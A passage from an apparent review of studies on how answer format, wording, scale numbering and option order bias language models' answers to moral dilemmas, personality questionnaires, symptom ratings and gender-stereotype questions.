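|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| German | 97% | 58% | 59% |
| French | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| Chinese | 96% | 21% | 47% |
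| Japanese | 80% | – | 42% |
| Korean | 77% | 41% | 42% |

(The headings are English examples. Each language had its own wordings, and the Japanese questions had no close match for "Wasn't it wrong?")

The wording of the question often mattered more than the language. In English, nearly all replies to "Don't you think…?" fitted the polarity-based pattern, but most replies to "Do you not agree?" did not. Models also differed. In reply to the Japanese question "Do you not oppose…?", Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Qwen mostly used *hai* to mean that they opposed the act, while Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral mostly used it to mean that they did not.

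People vary too, but Huang and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so it is unclear whether the models reproduce the habits of each language's speakers.

An unexpected "yes" to a negative question is therefore poor evidence of acquiescence. When Huang and colleagues applied their fixed rule to these answers, the apparent yes-no bias changed direction in 19 of the 48 combinations. The sentences after the opening word had changed little. Scores from those sentences correlated at 0.94 with scores from free replies, but at only 0.67 with scores from the opening words of the same replies.

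### Getting the judgement out

Huang tested three ways of measuring a model's judgement without relying on a single yes-no answer.

One way to separate the judgement from the answer is to ask for ratings. The 24 versions of the rating question gave similar results, with a typical spread of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to +1. Huang contrasts this with shifts of up to 0.9 between two versions of a yes-no question, although a spread across many versions is not quite the same measure as a shift between two. The models were also less sensitive than people to negative numbers on a scale. Switching to scales such as −10 to +10 changed their average stance by 0.06 or less, whereas numbering a scale from −5 instead of 0 had raised Germans' ratings of their own success by nearly a tenth of the scale's length.

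Varying a question is far more informative than repeating it. In 40% of cases, a model gave exactly the same rating every time it received the same question. Random variation between repeats typically accounted for only about a tenth of the differences between versions of a question.

Another remedy is to average over balanced forms, as in any flip pair. This cancels the pulls but can't recover information they have destroyed. Since p+ and p- must both lie between 0 and 1, a pull of −0.91 limits the stance to at most 0.09 in either direction. Averaging Sonnet 4.5's answers would at best show which way it leaned, but not how strongly.

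The third is to let the model decide in its own words and have a second model classify the decision. Huang collected 23,035 such replies from 21 configurations, and judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. The judges' few disagreements were all about whether the model had decided, not which course it had chosen. Huang checked 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' verdicts and found the same uncertainty about whether some replies were decisions.

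In the typical configuration, the free-text decisions correlated at 0.87 with both the ratings and the averages over balanced forms. Agreement between such different methods is good evidence that the models have fairly consistent views on these dilemmas. But every method used the same story, so a bias from how the story was told would affect them all. The omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found could be such a bias, because changing the answer format does not change which course of action involves doing nothing.

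Free-text answers show which side a model takes, but they are less useful for telling a mild preference from a firm one. In the six-language study, 81% of the scores from free-text answers were at one end of the scale or the other, compared with 49% of those from lettered choices. About 15% of the free-text answers did not take a clear side, and a researcher has to decide how to count those.

### Eighteen familiar dilemmas

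Huang's dilemmas are few, and because they come from published research, the models may have been trained on them. That matters less for comparisons between two wordings of the same dilemma than for claims about what a model believes.

The risk is greatest with the most famous dilemma, the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four OpenAI models, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time and usually avoided a clear answer. When the prompt described the situation instead of naming it, GPT-4o said yes every time. Its low score came from reluctance to give advice, not from an objection to pulling the lever.

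Himmelreich also reversed the order of the permitted answers. With "No or Yes", GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell from 100% to 88%. The model still answered yes in another version that swapped the meanings of the two words. In a related dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, putting "No" first raised the reasoning model o3's "no" answers from 40% to 66%. Most of the increase came from fewer refusals, so the order of the options can affect whether a model answers as well as what it answers.

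A model's answers to the same question can change over time. GPT-4o said yes to the original trolley question 30% of the time on March 5, 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same model version. Huang found a similar change in Sonnet 4.6 between June and August, when a measure of its position preference roughly halved while its overall yes-no pull stayed at −0.27. Companies can alter the software around a model without changing its name, so when two wordings are tested weeks apart, the effect of the date may be mixed with the effect of the wording.

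To test whether the results held for other dilemmas, Huang used the fitted curves for Haiku 4.5 to predict its answers to ten new ones, five of them about AI. On average, the predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49, while the predicted position pull was −0.37 and the observed pull was −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, correlating with the results at only 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. A model's average pull is therefore not enough to correct its answer to a single moral question.

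## Personality and other rating scales given to language models

Models' ratings of moral choices agreed well with their free-text decisions, but their ratings of themselves are harder to trust. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave models the Big Five Inventory, which asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree with 44 statements about themselves. Agreeing with "I see myself as someone who is talkative" raises the extraversion score, while agreeing with the same statement about being "reserved" lowers it.

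If a model answers 4 to both, reverse-scoring the second answer puts its extraversion at the midpoint, 3, as it would for a person. A test with only statements like the first would give the model a 4 and make it look outgoing, while one with only statements like the second would give it a 2 and make it look shy. If the model answered 4 to everything, a test without reversed statements would also make it look organised, kind and anxious.

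### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that about a million people had completed online. After reverse-scoring, they calculated each respondent's "agree bias":

agree bias = average score on forward statements − average score on reversed statements

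Someone who answers by content should score about the same on both kinds of statement, so their bias, the difference between the two scores, should be about zero. Someone who answers 5 to everything would score 5 on the forward statements and 1 on the reversed ones, a bias of 4. People's average bias was close to zero, while the bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. About one person in nine had a bias at least as large as GPT-4's. Research on people defines agreement tendency as half of this difference, so the models' answers were about 0.3 to 0.75 points too high.

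Sühr and colleagues also tested whether models' answers form the five groups that give the Big Five its name. The models answered a 60-item questionnaire while playing 100 characters, each described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike." When people answer, their responses to statements about the same trait correlate, and forward statements correlate negatively with reversed ones. No model reproduced this structure, although GPT-4 partly separated forward from reversed statements.

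One index measures how well five traits explain the answers, and a score of 0.95 is acceptable. GPT-4 scored between 0.53 and 0.58, and the other two models scored between 0.24 and 0.36. People also fell short, scoring 0.71 on a different questionnaire. Adding a factor for acquiescence brought the fit for people's answers to an acceptable level or close to it, but the same calculation produced no solution for any of the models.

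The character descriptions are a weakness of this test. A statement that someone loves to hike gives a model little information about how anxious or organised they are. If the descriptions did not vary on all five traits, even a model that imitated the characters well might not produce five groups.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that researchers need not check this structure if a test is reliable and its scores relate as expected to other tests and to behaviour. Such evidence can show that a test detects a personality assigned in the prompt. It is less convincing for a model's default personality, because a habit of agreeing can also make a test look reliable.

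### Fifty-six models compared

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) studied why models' psychological profiles differ. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to forward statements with their average answers to reversed statements, without reverse-scoring either.

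Respondents differ mainly in the trait if the correlation is negative, and in how readily they choose high numbers if it is positive.

| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 |

If the trait and the habit are unrelated, the habit's share of the differences between respondents is (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, this gives 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

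Five of the models gave the same number to every statement, but without them the correlations were still between 0.55 and 0.74. Trouble with negation does not explain the result either, because leaving out the reversed statements that contained a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

These percentages describe the differences between models, not the answers of any one model. Developers train most chatbots to be helpful and polite, so the models' traits may hardly differ. Even a modest bias would then account for most of the remaining differences. In the ten proprietary models, the typical size of the bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about double the human median on openness and extraversion.

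The bias was towards high answers in some models and low answers in others, so acquiescence describes only some of them. However, all three models that Sühr and colleagues tested leaned towards agreement.

Meyer and colleagues then examined 29 scales and tasks measuring personality or willingness to take risks. Where all or nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which researchers would usually take as a sign of a reliable test. On balanced scales, the average correlation was close to zero. Much of the apparent reliability therefore came from a habit of giving similar answers regardless of what the items said, as may also have happened when Adorno and colleagues chose the most consistent items for the F scale.

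Gambling tasks had the same problem. If the risky choice is always option B, a model that tends to pick B whatever the option says will appear risk-seeking.

### Saying yes or looking good

A model may also get a flattering profile because it gives the answers that people admire. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 questions, starting a new chat for each batch. A larger batch makes it easier to tell that the questions come from a personality test. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised that they came from such a test more than 90% of the time.

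When GPT-4 was asked 20 questions at a time instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and its scores on the other four traits, which are more desirable, rose by between 0.73 and 0.96 points. The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Every tested model's scores moved in the desirable direction. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as asking it five questions at once.

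Acquiescence could have contributed if larger batches made GPT-4 agree more. Salecha and colleagues tested this by rewording the questionnaire so that agreeing always counted against the trait. More acquiescence would then have lowered GPT-4's scores on the four desirable traits. Its answers still became more desirable, by an average of 0.37 points, so acquiescence alone cannot explain the original result. The shift was 0.76 points when agreeing always counted towards the trait.

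Acquiescence may not explain the whole gap between 0.76 and 0.37. The original questionnaire mixed both kinds of statement, so its result should have fallen between those two figures, but it was 0.82. The reversed statements contained negations, which may have affected GPT-4's answers in some other way.

Comparing batch sizes can't reveal a tendency to agree that is equally strong in every batch, because it cancels out in the comparison. GPT-4 could therefore have both a tendency to agree and a tendency to give socially desirable answers. A balanced questionnaire would correct for the first but not the second, which depends on what each statement says.

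### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to design questions in which neither answer was more flattering. They paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits, such as "Am the life of the party" and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy." Respondents indicated on a seven-point scale which statement described them better.

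GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability on a scale from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18. As a check, both models also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

Having a model compare paired statements should also reduce acquiescence. If the model tends to accept any description of itself, both statements in a pair become more attractive and the effect cancels out. The model could still favour the statement on the left or the right.

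Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 50 invented people with known scores on five personality traits. They answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression, both by rating 60 statements separately and by comparing the same statements in 30 pairs. Trying to impress shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models rated statements separately, but for only 4 when they compared pairs.

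However, scores from the pairs generally matched the invented people's traits less closely, with most correlations still at least 0.50. The weaker match may be partly due to fewer answers, since the models gave 60 ratings but made only 30 comparisons.

Comparisons also give less information about the level of a trait. Someone who is more lively than imaginative could be high on both traits or low on both. Okada and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate the levels from all the comparisons, instead of counting how often each trait was chosen.

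The experiment shows that matched pairs limit the effect of an instruction to make a good impression. It did not test whether they would prevent the shift that Salecha and colleagues saw in models that had not been told to make a good impression.

Asking a model to choose between options or to rate them can lead to the same conclusions. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either choose one of three ways of handling their emotions or rate all three from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation with the characters' personalities had the same direction in both formats. Response habits may have less effect when a model plays a detailed character than when it answers questions about itself.

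### Reversing and renumbering the scale

Reversing the answer scale so that 1 means "strongly agree" does not correct for a model's preference for high numbers. A model that always answers 4 will disagree with both "talkative" and "reserved" instead of agreeing with both. When Meyer and colleagues reversed the answer scale for open models, the models' answers still seemed much more consistent on one-directional scales than on balanced ones. The researchers suggest reversing the answer scale for only half the statements, but have not tested this.

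Presenting the scale in both directions can still help to identify the habit. A model that switches from agreeing with everything to disagreeing with everything when the scale is reversed is choosing answers by their number or position, while one that still agrees with everything is choosing them by their meaning.

Separating a preference for "1" from a preference for the first option takes more versions of the scale. For ratings of moral statements, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) varied both the order of the answers and the direction of the numbering, and also used scales with words alone. This kind of crossed design could separate the two preferences, but the prompts were varied to reduce bias, so estimating each preference would require a further comparison between versions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also used answers in words, listed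 from high to low and from low to high. Using words removes any preference for a number, but not for a position.

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) ran a larger test of renumbering. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. The 16 scales had 3 to 21 points. Some included negative numbers, and some allowed decimals.

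Jo and colleagues converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and found that changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale. Detailed scoring criteria did not make the scores more stable, but more reasoning could do so for the open models.

Toxicity scores changed most, especially when negative numbers were added. Toxicity runs from none to a lot and has no natural opposite, but a scale from −5 to +5 may lead a model to rate text as if it had one, such as kindness. Schwarz and colleagues gave a similar explanation for people's ratings of their own success.

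Jo and colleagues' figure of 0.10 measures the size of score changes regardless of direction, so the average rating could stay the same while individual scores moved up and down. Some change is also unavoidable when a scale has few points. For example, a text that scores 0.25 on a fine scale has to become 0 or 0.5 on a three-point scale of whole numbers. The scale reversal in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did shift a small model's average answers, but that experiment did not separate the possible causes either.

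None of these results isolates a preference for the digit 1, the top of the scale or the middle. Meyer and colleagues come closest by showing that many models favour one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content, but the cause could be the number, the position or the word "agree".

### Rating other people's symptoms

Response habits also matter when a model rates someone else. In the depression study described at the start, Lin combined 11 models with different instructions, answer labels and scoring methods to create 880 "raters". In total scores across the eight symptoms, the choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for only 10.5%.

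Models that ranked people equally well could still flag very different numbers of people as depressed. In typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B would flag 24% of people and Mistral 7B would flag 80%. Among raters that ranked people reasonably well, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of people on average.

A model that rates everyone too severely resembles a person who agrees too readily, because both add roughly the same amount to every answer. But a higher rating always means more depression on this questionnaire, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether a model favours one end of the scale or judges the interviews too severely.

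Both the interpretation of symptoms and the answer letters seem to affect models' ratings. Telling models to count only symptoms that people had explicitly reported changed the interpretation, and it reduced the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. Interpretation can't explain the effect of swapping the answer letters, because the interviews and symptom descriptions stayed the same. The swap changed 21% of decisions even when every rater had to flag the same number of people, so the letters affected how models ranked people as well as how many they flagged.

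Using digits instead of letters improved the ranking. Lin measured the ranking by the chance that a rater scores someone whose own questionnaire indicates depression higher than someone whose questionnaire does not. The median was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters; guessing would give 0.50.

Lin also corrected the raters by using 40 people's own questionnaires to reset the threshold for flagging someone. This raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement between raters from 40% to 20%. Researchers have no comparable standard for a model's personality, so they can't correct its self-ratings in the same way.

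### One stereotype, three answer formats

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models 360 questions about men and women. The models answered by multiple choice, by rating their agreement with statements, or in their own words.

In one story, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy fears failing because maths is too hard. When asked who was bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from a list. It also strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths, but answered "The boy" when responding in its own words.

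Half the questions did not give enough information for an answer. The table shows the models' bias on these, from −100 (always against the stereotype) to +100 (always in line with it).

| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement scale | Own words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 |

Mistral was the most biased model in the multiple-choice format and the least biased when it answered in its own words. Gemma's average score on the agreement scale was almost zero. About 24% of its answers strongly favoured the stereotype, but equally extreme answers in the other direction cancelled them out. Merzlyakova and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping that the average conceals.

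A response habit could produce the same pattern. The models rated "The girl is bad at maths" and "The boy is bad at maths" separately. A model that strongly disagreed with both would appear to reject the stereotype in the first answer and support it in the second. Its answers might reflect a habit of disagreeing or simply a lack of evidence for either statement. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that strong disagreement can express uncertainty.

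Reversing the numbers had no systematic effect on the bias scores, but this is weak evidence against a preference for high numbers. A model with that preference would agree with both statements on one scale and disagree with both on the other, so its two answers would cancel out on either scale. The results do count against a strong pull to the middle, since the models seldom used the midpoint to show uncertainty, whereas people often do.

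In the multiple-choice format, reordering the options changed Mistral's score from 7.4 to 30.7 on questions with labels such as "man" and "woman". In the free-text format, another model sorted the replies and counted refusals as "unknown", so a low score may reflect caution rather than a lack of stereotypes.

### Checking a reported trait

Anyone who reads that a model is extraverted or anxious should first check whether the test had equal numbers of forward and reversed statements, and whether both kinds gave similar scores. If the scores differed, the reported trait depends on which statements the researchers happened to use. Some tests also have built-in checks. *MindShift* (2025) gave models the MMPI and used the test's measure of inconsistent answers to identify untrustworthy profiles.

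The researchers should also have used the scale in both directions and published the two results separately. Averaging them can cancel a preference for high numbers, but it hides its size. If the answers are unordered options, shuffling them serves the same purpose.

Repeating each question shows how much of a score is chance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes asking each question 30 times. For the seven models whose log probabilities were available, the average answers correlated at 0.999 with the averages calculated from those probabilities. But repetition can't detect a response habit, because a model that answers 4 to every question will give the same answer each time.

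The ratings should also agree with what the model writes when it has no scale to use. A researcher could ask a model how it would spend a free evening, or give it a conversation in which it could be talkative or reserved, and have judges who have not seen its ratings assess the replies. Free text can be as stable as a fixed format. Ahnert and colleagues had large models predict people's survey answers in free text and then classify their own replies. Agreement across option orders and labels was 0.76, about the same as when the models had to write one of the valid options.
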